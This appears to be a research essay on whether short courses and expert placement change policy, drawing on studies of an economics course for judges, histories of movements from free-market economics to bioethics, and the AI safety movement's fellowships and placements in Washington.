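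The method also requires graduates and their colleagues to hear similar cases. If graduates could choose cases in which the regulator had a weak argument, they would rule against it more often without having changed their minds. Federal appeals courts assign nearly all cases to three-judge panels at random, and trial courts assign them at random among the judges in a courthouse. Other researchers have found that assignments in four appeals courts were not fully random, but the main results held when Ash and colleagues excluded those courts.

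They used about 200,000 appeals court cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003. They took the attendance records from the Center's annual reports, correspondence with the Center and a list that Butler had published.

### What changed after the course

The estimates in the table come from the 2024 manuscript, which has almost the same abstract as the published article. Each is an average over the first five or six years after the course, or over all the years in the data.

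| Outcome | First five or six years | All years |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals court opinions | Up 0.36 standard deviations | Up 0.03, not distinguishable from zero |
| Appeals court votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 points | Up 17 points |
| Conservative votes in economic appeals | Up 30 points | Up 5 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Conservative votes in other appeals | Up 6 points, not distinguishable from zero | Up 3 points, not distinguishable from zero |
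| Convicted defendants sent to prison | Up 6 points | Up 5 points |

To measure economic language, the researchers used software that learns which words appear in similar contexts, and scored each opinion by how close its words were to a short list of terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". This picks up economic reasoning even when a judge avoids the jargon. A rise of 0.36 standard deviations would move a typical opinion from the middle of the ranking to about the 64th percentile. The effect was larger before 1987, when the ideas were newer. It later disappeared, but this is partly an artifact of the method, because the judges in the comparison group eventually took the same course. Graduates did not use more statistical language, so they seem to have learned the economic concepts better than the statistical methods.

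The votes against agencies matter more because they are actual decisions. The agencies included the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, and the Environmental Protection Agency. The result for these votes was also the only appeals court result that held up when the sample included judges who had never attended, although the effect fell to about 10 points.

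There are good reasons to doubt the 16-point figure. In the manuscript's data, judges already vote against these agencies 87 percent of the time on average, so an average judge's rate could rise by only 13 points. Future graduates started about four points lower than judges who never attended, which adds only a little room for an increase. The result also depends on how the votes are weighted. The researchers' main analysis gives each judge's year the same weight, however many cases the judge decided. When they weighted every vote equally, the short-run effect disappeared and the effect over all years fell to about 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. They attribute this partly to larger effects in the early years, when courts had fewer cases. Even if that is correct, 16 points is a poor guide to the effect in a typical case.

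The sentencing result is odder, because the course paid little attention to criminal law. Trial judges sent about 44 percent of defendants to prison, and graduates did so more often after attending. This estimate held up under equal weighting and when judges who never attended were added. Sentences also became about 20 percent longer, though that figure is less certain. But the sentencing data start in 1992, so they allow a before-and-after comparison only for judges who attended in the programme's last years. The result also failed a stricter test for trends that began before the course.

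The increase in prison sentences was 8 points for other crimes and 5 for drug crimes. Ash and colleagues connect the smaller increase for drug crimes to Friedman, who opened his lectures by arguing for the legalisation of drugs, but the two estimates are too imprecise to tell apart.

The figures for conservative votes come from a sample of about 5 percent of appeals that other scholars had coded by hand. Ash and colleagues use the smaller, all-years estimate to calculate that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in judicial conservatism since the mid-1970s. The estimate's standard error is larger than the estimate itself, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to more than a third.

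Manne had used antitrust to raise money, but it is unclear whether the course changed antitrust decisions. The abstract of Ash, Chen and Naidu's 2022 draft of *Ideas Have Consequences* listed laxer antitrust enforcement among the course's effects, but the published abstract does not. The 2024 manuscript has only a few hundred antitrust votes, and most of its antitrust estimates are too noisy to show an effect in either direction.

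### Did the ideas spread to untrained judges?

An earlier draft, which The Intercept covered in 2018, also claimed that judges who had not taken the course began to use more economic language after sitting on a panel with a graduate. Naidu told The Intercept that the ideas spread "like a virus" into criminal cases.

The later manuscript no longer includes the result about colleagues. Ash and coauthors tested whether judges changed their language or votes as more of their colleagues took the course, and found little evidence that they did. They found no evidence of this within individual panels. They describe one suggestive case from 1981, a lawsuit against AT&T in which Irving Kaufman, who had not attended the course, wrote a long passage on marginal cost. Another judge on his panel had taken the course two years earlier.

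Graduates could still affect other judges through precedent, since a judge unfamiliar with marginal cost may have to follow a rule based on it. Between 1976 and 2005, graduates wrote the lead opinion in 28,720 appeals, and later appeals court cases cited those opinions more than 300,000 times.

### Other explanations

Graduates' votes against agencies had begun to rise in the three years before they attended. Some may already have been turning against regulation and signed up for that reason. The earlier rise disappears under several reasonable changes to the analysis, but Ash and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out this explanation.

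The teaching also continued after the two weeks. Graduates could take advanced courses reserved for people who had completed the basic one, and the Center kept sending them reading material and invitations. Republican appointees who had attended were also more likely to join the Federalist Society. So part of the measured effect may come from years of contact with a network.

The effect of the one-sided teaching is harder to separate from the effect of the economics itself. Ash and colleagues argue that economics was especially persuasive because academics with reputations to protect have to report what their analysis shows, even when they have a preferred answer. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group of judges who spent two weeks at a hotel learning another subject from equally eminent teachers. Naidu himself told The Intercept that a course based on the economics of 2018 would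 have led to different views on policy.

The results also don't show whether the decisions got better. In a 2025 Econlib post, an economist who had attended a parallel programme at the same Center argued that the course had improved rulings by helping judges understand economic arguments, which have little influence when experts present them obscurely. Other researchers had found that parties were less likely to appeal graduates' antitrust decisions. However, later judges did not cite graduates' opinions more often after the course. People who think the agencies were right will think the same votes did harm.

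### Utility regulators and Brazilian mayors

State commissions in the United States decide how much profit electricity and gas companies may earn for their shareholders. *The Utility of Finance* (Azgad-Tromer and Talley, 2017), a preliminary working paper, compared more than 800 of these decisions with a standard finance model in which investors should earn more only for taking more risk. The commissions did not follow the model. They tended to allow a return of about 10 percent, and the margin over safe government bonds widened even as utility shares became less risky.

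Some commissioners and their staff attended a week-long workshop on economic regulation, which added a full day of finance in 2008. Commissions that received the finance training later allowed utilities returns about half a percentage point lower. Because commissions chose whether to attend, the most useful comparison is with those that went to the workshop but did not get the finance day. There, the effect was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for each utility's size, debts and profits. The training also did little to make commissions respond to differences in risk, the main change that following the model would require. Talley taught the finance day every year, so a replication by somebody else would be valuable.

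*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) is the best-designed of these studies and tested the shortest course, a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The researchers worked with an association of Brazilian municipalities that was holding a convention for newly elected mayors, and invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to the session. The presenter described several trials in which such letters had worked, and each mayor who came received a short written summary.

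About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended. The researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and found that attending had raised the use of reminders by about 10 percentage points, from a base of 32 percent. The margin of error is wide, and the true effect could be close to zero. Tax officials, who had less reason than mayors to exaggerate, gave answers that implied the same increase.

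The letters were an easy case because they are cheap and uncontroversial, and mayors wanted the revenue and had the power to send them. In a separate experiment, the researchers showed officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes, which cost far more than the letters. The officials changed their beliefs, and those who became more optimistic were willing to give up more for practical advice on running such a programme. But the researchers did not measure whether anyone started one. They also acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well as the session on letters.

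### What carries over to AI courses

None of these studies tested a course on AI, and most officials who might take one have less freedom than a federal judge. A judge casts her own vote and needs no party's support to keep her job, so a course she took in 1980 could still affect her rulings in 2000. A congressional aide advises a member, who must also consider party leaders and voters, and the aide may leave within a few years. Even if a course changed the aide's mind as much as the judge's, it would affect the law less.

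Training staff can still be worthwhile. Azgad-Tromer and Talley counted a commission as trained if at least one commissioner or staff member had attended. In Brazil, tax officials' beliefs about reminder letters became more accurate even though the invitations had gone to the mayors. Knowledge can evidently spread within an office, at least when the office is small and the message is simple.

It also matters how well established the material is. Manne's teachers applied economics to law in controversial ways, but the economics itself was mainstream. Some of what an AI course might cover is similarly well established, such as how developers train a model or what a particular safety test measures. Forecasts of catastrophe are not, and a teacher who presents both with the same confidence may lose the trust of officials who notice the difference.

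AI also changes much faster than price theory. Naidu complained that judges were still using a version of law and economics that had "fossilized" in the 1970s. What officials learn about AI could be out of date within a year or two, so follow-up is more important than it was for Manne.

A short session probably works best when it recommends something specific that officials already have the authority and a reason to do. For example, an agency that buys AI systems might add a safety test to its contracts. The Brazilian result is much weaker evidence on whether an afternoon of teaching would persuade a legislator to support a licensing system that powerful companies oppose.

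Organisers should not rely on what participants say about a course. Butler used to tell departing judges that "there really should not be many different results in your cases", and the research suggests he was wrong. A better test would fill an oversubscribed course by lottery and then compare the later work of winners and losers, such as the amendments they draft or the contract terms they write. Even if every winner attended, the test would need about 700 officials to detect an effect as big as the one in Brazil, so a course with thirty places a year could not produce a reliable answer on its own.

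## How did other movements place experts in governments and think tanks, and which failed?

Few movements have had the chance to teach federal judges, so most have looked for other ways to reach decision-makers. Free-market economists started with intellectuals and expected politicians to follow. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, took plans and names of potential appointees directly to new presidents. Bioethicists became the authorities on a subject that doctors had neglected. Muehlhauser's 2017 comparison for Open Philanthropy covers several such cases, along with two movements that had almost no success. He studied only bioethics closely and warned that his impressions of the rest were more likely to be wrong.

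### Free-market economists

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist, came to the London School of Economics in 1931 as a counterweight to John Maynard Keynes, who wanted governments to manage the economy. By then the Depression had made markets look indefensible, and Hayek advised waiting for it to end. According to *Mountain Views*, The Nation's review of Angus Burgin's history of the movement, economists who wanted to be useful found this advice deeply unsatisfying and increasingly ignored him.

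In 1944 Hayek published *The Road to Serfdom*, which warned that economic planning leads to tyranny. Reader's Digest printed an abridged version that kept the polemics but dropped passages on how a minimum wage might be compatible with competition. Companies ordered reprints for their employees. Hayek appreciated the acclaim but thought he had lost his standing as a scholar, later saying, "I discredited myself by publishing The Road to Serfdom."

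In 1947 Friedrich Hayek gathered just under forty academics and other intellectuals at a Swiss resort near Mont Pèlerin. The meeting led to the Mont Pelerin Society, which promised not to "conduct propaganda" or align itself with a party. It gave people who felt outnumbered a place to argue among friends.

Hayek believed that politicians act on ideas that intellectuals spread decades earlier. By intellectuals he meant the journalists, teachers and novelists who pass scholars' ideas on to everyone else. He thought a movement that entered politics too early would be fighting over questions that earlier thinkers had already settled. In his view, it should develop its ideas among scholars, then win over the intellectuals, and only then politicians.

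Kerry Vaughan's *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals* describes how this strategy produced think tanks. Antony Fisher, a former fighter pilot who had read the Reader's Digest version of Hayek's book, asked Hayek whether he should go into politics. Hayek told him to reach the intellectuals instead. Fisher founded the Institute of Economic Affairs in London in 1955, and profits from chicken farming soon helped get it going. The institute published more than 300 works over three decades. Fisher also set up a foundation that helped start 36 similar institutes in 18 countries.

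The movement's opportunity came in the 1970s. Inflation and unemployment rose together in several large economies, although Keynesian economists of the time expected inflation to fall when unemployment rose. The international system of fixed exchange rates also collapsed. The Chicago economist Milton Friedman said the role of thinkers was to "keep options open" until events made a change inevitable. Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan took office within two years of each other, and both drew on the movement's ideas.

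In Chile, a military coup brought a group of US-trained economists into government. From the mid-1950s, the US government funded a programme that sent Chilean students to study economics at the University of Chicago. Many came back to teach in Santiago, and a group of them drafted an economic plan before the coup of September 1973. Chilean voters had not chosen the plan, but General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship adopted much of it over the following years and made several of these "Chicago Boys" ministers. In the usual account, which Muehlhauser considers roughly accurate, their example prompted other Latin American governments to do the same.

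One member of the Mont Pelerin Society, writing on Econlib, doubts that the Society caused much of this. It waited more than thirty years for friendly politicians, and its leading theorists never held government posts. In the 1980s it had only about 400 members, and most journalists were still on the left. A member has some reason to play down the Society's power, since its critics portray it as a conspiracy, but these facts count against the view that Hayek's plan simply worked.

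The order of events also raises doubt about the Society's influence. President Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, appointed Paul Volcker to run the central bank in 1979, and Volcker fought inflation by restricting the money supply, broadly as Friedman had recommended. Inflation was evidently pushing both parties in that direction. By then the Society had split bitterly, and Friedman, who became its president in 1970, had come to think it should close. The think tanks and Friedman's books and columns probably did more than the Society's meetings, though the meetings may have helped to produce them. Muehlhauser suspects that support from businesses, which stood to gain, mattered most.

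Groups on the left have since copied the strategy. The Hewlett Foundation, a large American grantmaker, gave about $60 million to replace free-market thinking with a new economic paradigm. In 2019 it supported a special issue of the journal Democracy, and less than two years later several contributors had posts in the Biden administration. Heather Boushey joined the Council of Economic Advisers, and Jennifer Harris, who had directed the Hewlett programme, joined the National Security Council. The Econlib article points out that the Mont Pelerin Society worked differently, because Hayek wanted to change what future officials would take for granted. These people became officials themselves, which was closer to the Heritage Foundation's approach.

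### The Heritage Foundation

Two conservative congressional aides, Paul Weyrich and Edwin Feulner, founded Heritage in 1973 with money from the brewer Joseph Coors. They thought existing think tanks published too late to affect votes in Congress, so Heritage wrote short papers that a busy legislator could read before voting.

Heritage applied the same approach to presidents. A new administration has about eleven weeks between the election and the inauguration to decide what each department should do and whom to appoint. Heritage began preparing before the 1980 election, and soon after Reagan won, it gave his advisers a draft of *Mandate for Leadership*. The version published in 1981 was about 1,100 pages long and made some 2,000 recommendations, department by department. Reagan gave copies to his cabinet, and some of the contributors joined the administration.

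Heritage later said that the administration had adopted or begun about 60 percent of the recommendations in its first year. That figure is hard to interpret because Heritage did the counting, and because Reagan had campaigned on lower taxes and higher defence spending and would have carried out many of the proposals anyway. The book probably had more effect on obscure matters, where he had no firm views and his appointees needed a starting point.

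A movement also needs people to carry out its plans, because a president has to fill about 4,000 political posts. Project 2025, which Heritage organised with more than a hundred other conservative groups, went further than any earlier effort in preparing both plans and people. It included a new edition of *Mandate for Leadership*, published in 2023, a database of possible appointees, online training for them, and a playbook for the first 180 days.

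The published plan became a liability during the 2024 campaign. Democrats quoted it constantly, and Donald Trump said he knew nothing about it. After winning, he appointed several people who had written parts of it. Russell Vought, who wrote the chapter on the president's own office, became director of the White House budget office, and Brendan Carr, who wrote about the Federal Communications Commission, became its chairman. But Vought had already run the budget office in Trump's first term, and Carr had sat on the commission since 2017, so their appointments are poor evidence that the database worked. A better test would be how many junior posts went to people whom nobody near Trump already knew.

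Heritage's approach is fast, but it depends on one party winning. It also ties the experts to that party, which would be a serious drawback for a group that wants both parties to trust its technical advice.

### Nuclear arms control

American nuclear strategists had to persuade their own government, and then the Soviet Union, that defending a country against missiles can make it less safe. Most people find this idea strange at first.

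Suppose one superpower builds a missile shield over its cities. It could strike first, destroy most of the other side's missiles, and hope that the shield would stop the rest. The other side would build more missiles to overwhelm the shield, and in a crisis it might be tempted to fire them early, before they were destroyed. If neither side has a shield, neither can attack without expecting devastating retaliation, and both have less reason to fire early.

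Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) traces this reasoning to an American epistemic community of civilian strategists and scientists. Some were economists and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the air force. Others were physicists who had developed radar or the atomic bomb during the Second World War. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, several of these scientists joined a new committee that advised President Eisenhower. One member, Jerome Wiesner, had been staff director of a government study of nuclear defence, which convinced him that no amount of defence could prevent an enormous loss of life if the Soviet Union kept trying to match American forces.

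In Adler's account, the experts worked out the theory, and the American government then chose it as the basis for negotiation. The ideas also spread to the Soviet Union, where scientists had been meeting their Western counterparts at the Pugwash conferences since 1957. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences.

Adler describes the community as several factions that shared enough ground to oppose rivals such as strategists who thought a nuclear war could be won. Even some scientists who wanted complete disarmament supported arms control as a temporary measure. Belfield cites the treaty as a precedent for influence by AI researchers, but notes that others doubt whether these researchers are cohesive enough on military AI to repeat that influence. If Adler is right, agreement on a few practical steps may be enough.

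The historian James Cameron gives politicians a much larger role. In *Double Game*, he argues that an abrupt change in public and congressional opinion in 1969 forced Nixon to give up the American missile defence system, even though Nixon still believed the United States needed a nuclear advantage. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Demise of America's First Missile Defense System* (2018), which introduces the book, describes three presidents hiding their true beliefs "behind a façade of strategic language". On this reading, the experts gave Nixon a respectable explanation for something he did reluctantly.

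The theory also doesn't explain what the negotiators left out. Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) recalls a 1985 complaint by Thomas Schelling, one of the theory's main authors, that later talks had concentrated on the number of weapons and neglected accuracy, speed and the number of warheads per target, which could make a first strike more tempting. Cameron thinks both governments had broader aims, such as stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and managing restless allies. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that governments often use such talks to gain an advantage over each other, so negotiations don't prove that they have learned to cooperate.

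Protesters can also claim some of the credit. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, summarises his research on several American campaigns, including the one against missile defence in the late 1960s. He found that protest could put arms control on a government's agenda but had little influence on the details once serious talks began.

These accounts are more compatible than their disagreements suggest. Public opposition made missile defence politically difficult, and the strategists had already explained why a government might want to trade it away. Nixon might have kept the system if the public had not opposed it. That opposition would have forced him to give something up even without the strategists' theory, but he would have found it much harder to defend a treaty that deliberately left both countries exposed to attack. The treaty lasted until the United States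 withdrew in 2002.

### Bioethics

American doctors could have kept control of medical ethics, but from 1903 until the 1970s the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles personally. In the 1960s, heart transplants and other new treatments raised questions that these principles did not answer, and research scandals damaged public trust. Most doctors regarded these problems as a distraction from treating patients.

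A few theologians and philosophers began to study these questions full time at centers funded by foundations. The Rockefeller Foundation supported the Hastings Center, which soon published the field's leading journal, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

When courts and government commissions needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were ready to give it because they had already studied the issues. Early hires at the Kennedy Institute wrote the Belmont Report, a statement of principles for research on human beings, and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which became the standard textbook. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 percent of schools required one by 1984. Doctors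 had written no textbooks for the course before it was required, so the new courses used the bioethicists' book.

Hospital ethics committees, which advise on hard cases such as whether to withdraw treatment, spread even faster. A 1983 survey of more than 400 hospitals with over 200 beds found committees in 4.3 percent. Bernt, Clark and colleagues cite estimates of under 1 percent for all American hospitals around then. By 1985 the figure was 60 percent, although differences between the surveys may explain some of the increase. Nearly all American hospitals now have some kind of ethics programme.

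The numbers overstate the bioethicists' power. In 1983, a presidential commission published a model law for setting up ethics committees, but *Society's Choices* (National Academies, 1995) reports that the commission also said the committees needed more study before anyone recommended them. That same year, the federal government issued the "Baby Doe" rules, which treated withholding care from severely impaired newborns as discrimination. The American Hospital Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics objected that local ethics review would be better. So some hospitals probably wanted committees to keep federal officials out, whatever they thought of bioethics.

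Many committees also had little to do. By the 2000s, 81 percent of general hospitals had an ethics consultation service, but a typical one had handled only three cases in the previous year. Doctors and nurses did most of the consulting. The bioethicists' main achievement was to get them to discuss cases using principles such as patient autonomy, rather than to decide the cases themselves.

The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, makes an unusually good argument that bioethics succeeded where doctors had not kept control of medical ethics. European doctors faced the same new technologies as American doctors, but their professional bodies had kept that control. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities, and Britain's health service quietly limited kidney dialysis to younger patients. Neither gave bioethicists much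 of a role. The United States differs from Europe in other ways, including how often patients go to court, but the comparison still supports Baker's argument.

Muehlhauser estimates that early funders spent only $10 million to $20 million on the field through the 1970s and thinks they "got lucky" with the effect. Many doctors disliked the result because they thought the newcomers lacked medical knowledge and were too cautious about new treatments. A group that takes up a neglected issue can write the first rules, but the people who neglected it may resent the group for a long time.

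### Environmental law

Environmentalists had millions of supporters, which the other movements lacked. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who said air and water pollution should get more government attention rose from 17 percent in 1965 to 53 percent in 1970. About 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. Local groups organised most of the day's roughly 12,000 events with little help from large foundations.

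The environmental movement hired most of its professional staff after the public had become involved. It had two full-time lobbyists in 1969, and its twelve leading organisations employed 40 by 1975. By then Congress had passed much of the most important environmental legislation, including laws on water pollution and endangered species.

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 became one of the environmental movement's most useful tools almost by accident. Senator Henry Jackson, a long-standing conservationist, came up with the bill. The large environmental organisations played virtually no part in passing it and did not think it very important even afterwards. The Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects in advance and to publish a detailed statement where those effects are significant. The provision on these statements was vaguely worded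 and was nearly left out of the final version.

Environmentalists later noticed that the wording gave them a way to sue. If an agency planned a dam or a motorway without a statement, or with a poor one, they could ask a court to stop the project until the agency had done the work properly. The first judges to hear such cases chose to read the law broadly, applying it to indirect as well as direct effects and expecting thorough research. Because delay is expensive, a lawsuit could change a project even if it did not permanently block it.

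This law did not come from a strategy, but the movement still needed lawyers and organisations to exploit it. About half of the thirty leading national environmental groups date from 1967 to 1973, and foundations gave nearly all the new ones seed money. These groups were the kind of support structure that Epp found behind the rights revolution, though much of it grew up around a law that already existed. Judges could also reduce what they had given the movement, as the Supreme Court did in 2025 when it told lower courts to defer much more to agencies about what a statement has to cover.

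It is hard to tell how much the experts added overall. Public concern might have produced clean air and water laws without them, since politicians in both parties wanted the credit. The experts' influence is easier to see in court, where public support is of little use.

### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Neither cryonics nor molecular nanotechnology has attracted much scientific attention or funding. Cryonics companies preserve people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future medicine will revive them. By 2017, after about fifty years, they had preserved roughly 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build tiny machines that would assemble objects atom by atom. Eric Drexler and a small group of supporters have promoted it since the mid-1980s.

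Muehlhauser noticed that both had begun with books and media appearances for a general audience, before their advocates had done much technical work. The publicity annoyed scientists in the nearest established fields, who saw people with little evidence getting more coverage than they did. Some of these scientists also wrongly suspected that the coverage had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by openly disparaging these fields, which were the obvious places to find recruits and research grants.

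The scientists retaliated. According to a history by a supporter of cryonics, who may be biased, specialists in freezing living tissue called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The specialists' professional societies changed their rules to keep cryonicists out. Some specialists threatened to boycott the only company that made suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. Drexler's supporters lost more, because the US government created a large national nanotechnology programme but mostly left him out, and the money went to more conventional chemistry and materials science.

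A simpler explanation for both failures is that the central claims may be wrong, or at least centuries early. Muehlhauser admits that this could fully explain them. The nanotechnology case is more worrying for other movements, because its advocates helped make the subject famous and the government decided to spend money on it, but established scientists were better placed to define "nanotechnology".

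### The trouble with studying winners

Studying only the movements that changed policy can't show whether conferences and fellowships helped them. If a hundred movements hold conferences and fund fellowships and ten of them change policy, a historian who studies only those ten may conclude that these methods work, even though the other ninety used them too. To find out whether fellowships help, she would need to know how often movements succeed without them, and hardly anybody has collected that information.

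Muehlhauser's choice of cases has this problem. He wanted cases that resembled early AI risk research and had good histories to read. Historians write many more books about movements that changed the world than about those that failed, so the second requirement favours successful ones. Vaughan adds that nearly all successful movements rewrite their own history. Antony Fisher's conversation with Hayek, for instance, is a story free-market think tanks like to tell about themselves.

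The two failures in Muehlhauser's comparison are limited evidence about which strategies work. A movement with a doubtful scientific claim may fail whatever it does, so the failure of cryonics doesn't show that popular books are a mistake. The environmentalists also courted the public, on a huge scale, and did well. It would be more useful to study a movement that had sound ideas, decent funding and a sensible plan but still had no effect. There must be many such movements, but they leave few records.

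Muehlhauser was also asking how fields grow rather than how they influence governments. By 2012, the John A. Hartford Foundation had spent $451 million on medical care for old people, mostly on obvious things such as training centres and research posts, and the field grew considerably. This is good evidence that money and patience can produce more specialists, but whether a legislature listens to them depends on many other things.

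Comparisons within a single case are more trustworthy because much else stays the same. For example, the conservative legal movement's regional law firms shared many donors with their more successful successors, and American and European doctors faced the same machines. The table shows what each movement had prepared, what gave it an opening, and how it stood with the established experts nearby.

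| Movement | Ready beforehand | Opening | Established experts nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-market economists | Theories, think tanks, trained economists | Inflation with unemployment; in Chile, a coup | Hostile at first, but the movement's leaders held university posts |
| Heritage Foundation | Policy plans and names | A sympathetic president | Mostly bypassed |
| Arms control | A theory of why defences were dangerous | The turn against missile defence in 1969 | Many officers found the ideas odd; the scientists were eminent themselves |
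| Bioethics | Institutes, a journal, scholars | Court cases and government commissions | Doctors had left the subject open |
| Environmental law | Rather little | A surge of public concern | Played little part in the story |
| Cryonics and nanotechnology | Popular books, little technical work | A federal nanotechnology programme, which others captured | Hostile, and able to exclude them |

Hayek's advice to avoid politics and wait does not hold for every movement. Heritage did the opposite and still gained influence, and bioethicists became authorities in little more than a decade. Patience may have suited the economists who followed Hayek because an entire profession disagreed with them.

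The evidence that an opening matters is much stronger. Friedman's ideas changed little between 1965 and 1980, and the case against missile defence was much the same before and after 1969, but in each case events made somebody in power want an alternative. This before-and-after comparison does not require a sample of failures, but it is prone to hindsight bias, because a historian can nearly always find some event shortly before a success.

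Preparation looks valuable but less essential than Friedman thought. Most of the successful movements had something officials could use at once, whether a draft policy or a textbook. The environmentalists did not, and a sympathetic senator supplied the law. Even they needed people who could recognise an opportunity and skilfully take it. Many think tank reports go unread, so having a plan ready cannot be enough.

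Relations with neighbouring experts also seem to matter. Bioethicists made much more progress in the United States, where doctors had ceded authority over the subject, than in Europe, where doctors had not. Drexler's supporters lost control of nanotechnology to chemists. AI safety advocates are in a more difficult position than the early bioethicists, because university researchers and large companies already claim to be the experts on AI. The advocates need some of these people as recruits and allies, so they have good reason to do respectable technical work and to be careful about insulting them.

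## What has the AI safety movement built so far?

The AI safety movement has built most of a pipeline into Washington, much of it since 2022. Several organisations train newcomers to AI policy, others place them in government offices, and a few think tanks employ them before, between and after spells in government. The pipeline is good at starting policy careers, but there is much less evidence that those careers have changed what governments do. The movement has barely begun working on courts and law faculties.

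### Recruitment and training

GovAI, a think tank founded at Yale in 2016, runs three-month fellowships for people who want to work on AI policy. GovAI reports that a record 74 people took part in 2025, the first year it hosted groups in both Washington and London.

GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* describes the Washington version of its fellowship. Candidates apply in writing, and some then take a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning. The stronger candidates do a paid work test, followed by an interview and reference checks. Fellows receive $21,000 and help with travel. They spend two weeks exploring the field, agree on a question with a supervisor, and write a report, article or op-ed about it. The finished piece helps newcomers because a Senate office can read it before deciding whether to hire them.

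GovAI wants people who are comfortable expressing uncertainty and seriously interested in using their careers to help with the transition to advanced AI. People who disagree about regulation can share that aim. A law student who joins a Federalist Society chapter has three years to find out whether its ideas appeal, but GovAI has only twelve weeks with its fellows, so it depends more on choosing the right people at the start.

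The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) does legal research, advises governments and companies, and runs fellowships and events. In 2025, LawAI grew from 20 to 28 staff, and its seasonal research fellowship attracted 9.5 times as many applications as the year before. Growing interest in AI probably explains most of that increase.

LawAI has also published work by people who disagree with each other. One working paper, by an author who favours significant regulation and another who prefers a hands-off approach, proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a safety law would take effect only once AI could do the compliance work cheaply. Supporters of regulation would have to wait, but opponents would have committed to the law in advance. The Federalist Society made such exchanges routine, but they are still fairly unusual in AI policy.

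The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit best known for placing experts in government, also runs a part-time Career Accelerator for people who are not ready to move to Washington. It lasts nine months and is online, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026). Each participant gets a mentor who works in policy. More than 60 people took part in the first two groups, and Horizon plans to take 100 to 150 or more a year.

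### Think tanks as employers

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, opened in 2019 and studies AI mainly as a national security issue. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped start it, described its hiring problem in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, and hiring them was "really risky". It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot looked for training programmes for the technical applicants, found very few, and later co-founded Horizon.

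RAND, which employed some of the strategists behind nuclear arms control, has become another large employer of AI policy researchers. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked in the Biden White House before becoming RAND's president in 2022. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is smaller and newer, focuses on advanced AI, and runs its own fellowship.

Many people also start out at think tanks. In 2022, Open Philanthropy ran the first class of what became the Horizon Fellowship. Ten of its fifteen fellows went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Horizon now sends all its junior fellows to think tanks.

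Judging by their biographies, it is hard to treat every fellow in that first class as a member of the movement. The movement's money helped them all into policy, but some had little to do with its main concern. Five of the fifteen worked on biosecurity. Only three biographies mention a research centre devoted to existential or long-term risk, and one of the AI fellows went to work on fairness in public services.

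### One fellow's route into government

Lisa Einstein was in the 2022 class. She had been studying for two master's degrees at Stanford, in computer science and international policy, and had led a research team for H. R. McMaster, Donald Trump's former national security adviser.

Horizon now selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Successful applicants then train part-time while keeping their existing jobs. In the programme's early years, the training took about ten weeks, mostly online, and covered who does what in Washington and how to write for policymakers. The 2027 class will train from January to March and finish with a weekend in Washington, where fellows will meet people who already work in the field.

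Matching comes next and takes about two months. Fellows decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Each office decides whether to make an offer, and most fellows receive more than one. Einstein went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect computer networks and services such as power and water.

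The host directs the fellow's work, and Horizon pays for it. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000. Horizon's call for the 2027 class, which Binghamton University reposted as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, offers $130,000. Junior fellows get $78,000, and fellows at a new senior level get at least $190,000. Junior fellows serve six months and the others serve a year, with a possible second term.

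Einstein stayed at CISA and became its senior adviser for AI in 2023 and its first chief AI officer in 2024, about two years after she had arrived as a fellow. Few agencies had anyone senior working on AI when she started, so she could rise much faster than she would have in an established field.

With her background, Einstein might well have found a government job anyway. Jack Titus, a fellow in the second class, had taught philosophy at a high school in Austin. He went to a think tank to work on subjects like AI assessment and export controls, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jack Titus*. The fellowship may have changed his career more than hers, although she reached the more powerful post.

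### Placements and retention

The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows by January 2026 and was preparing another 35, its largest class yet, according to its job notice *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). If all 35 found hosts, Horizon has placed at least 115 fellows since 2022. Horizon reports a placement rate at or near 100 percent and says that over 90 percent of alumni have moved into full-time policy or government roles.

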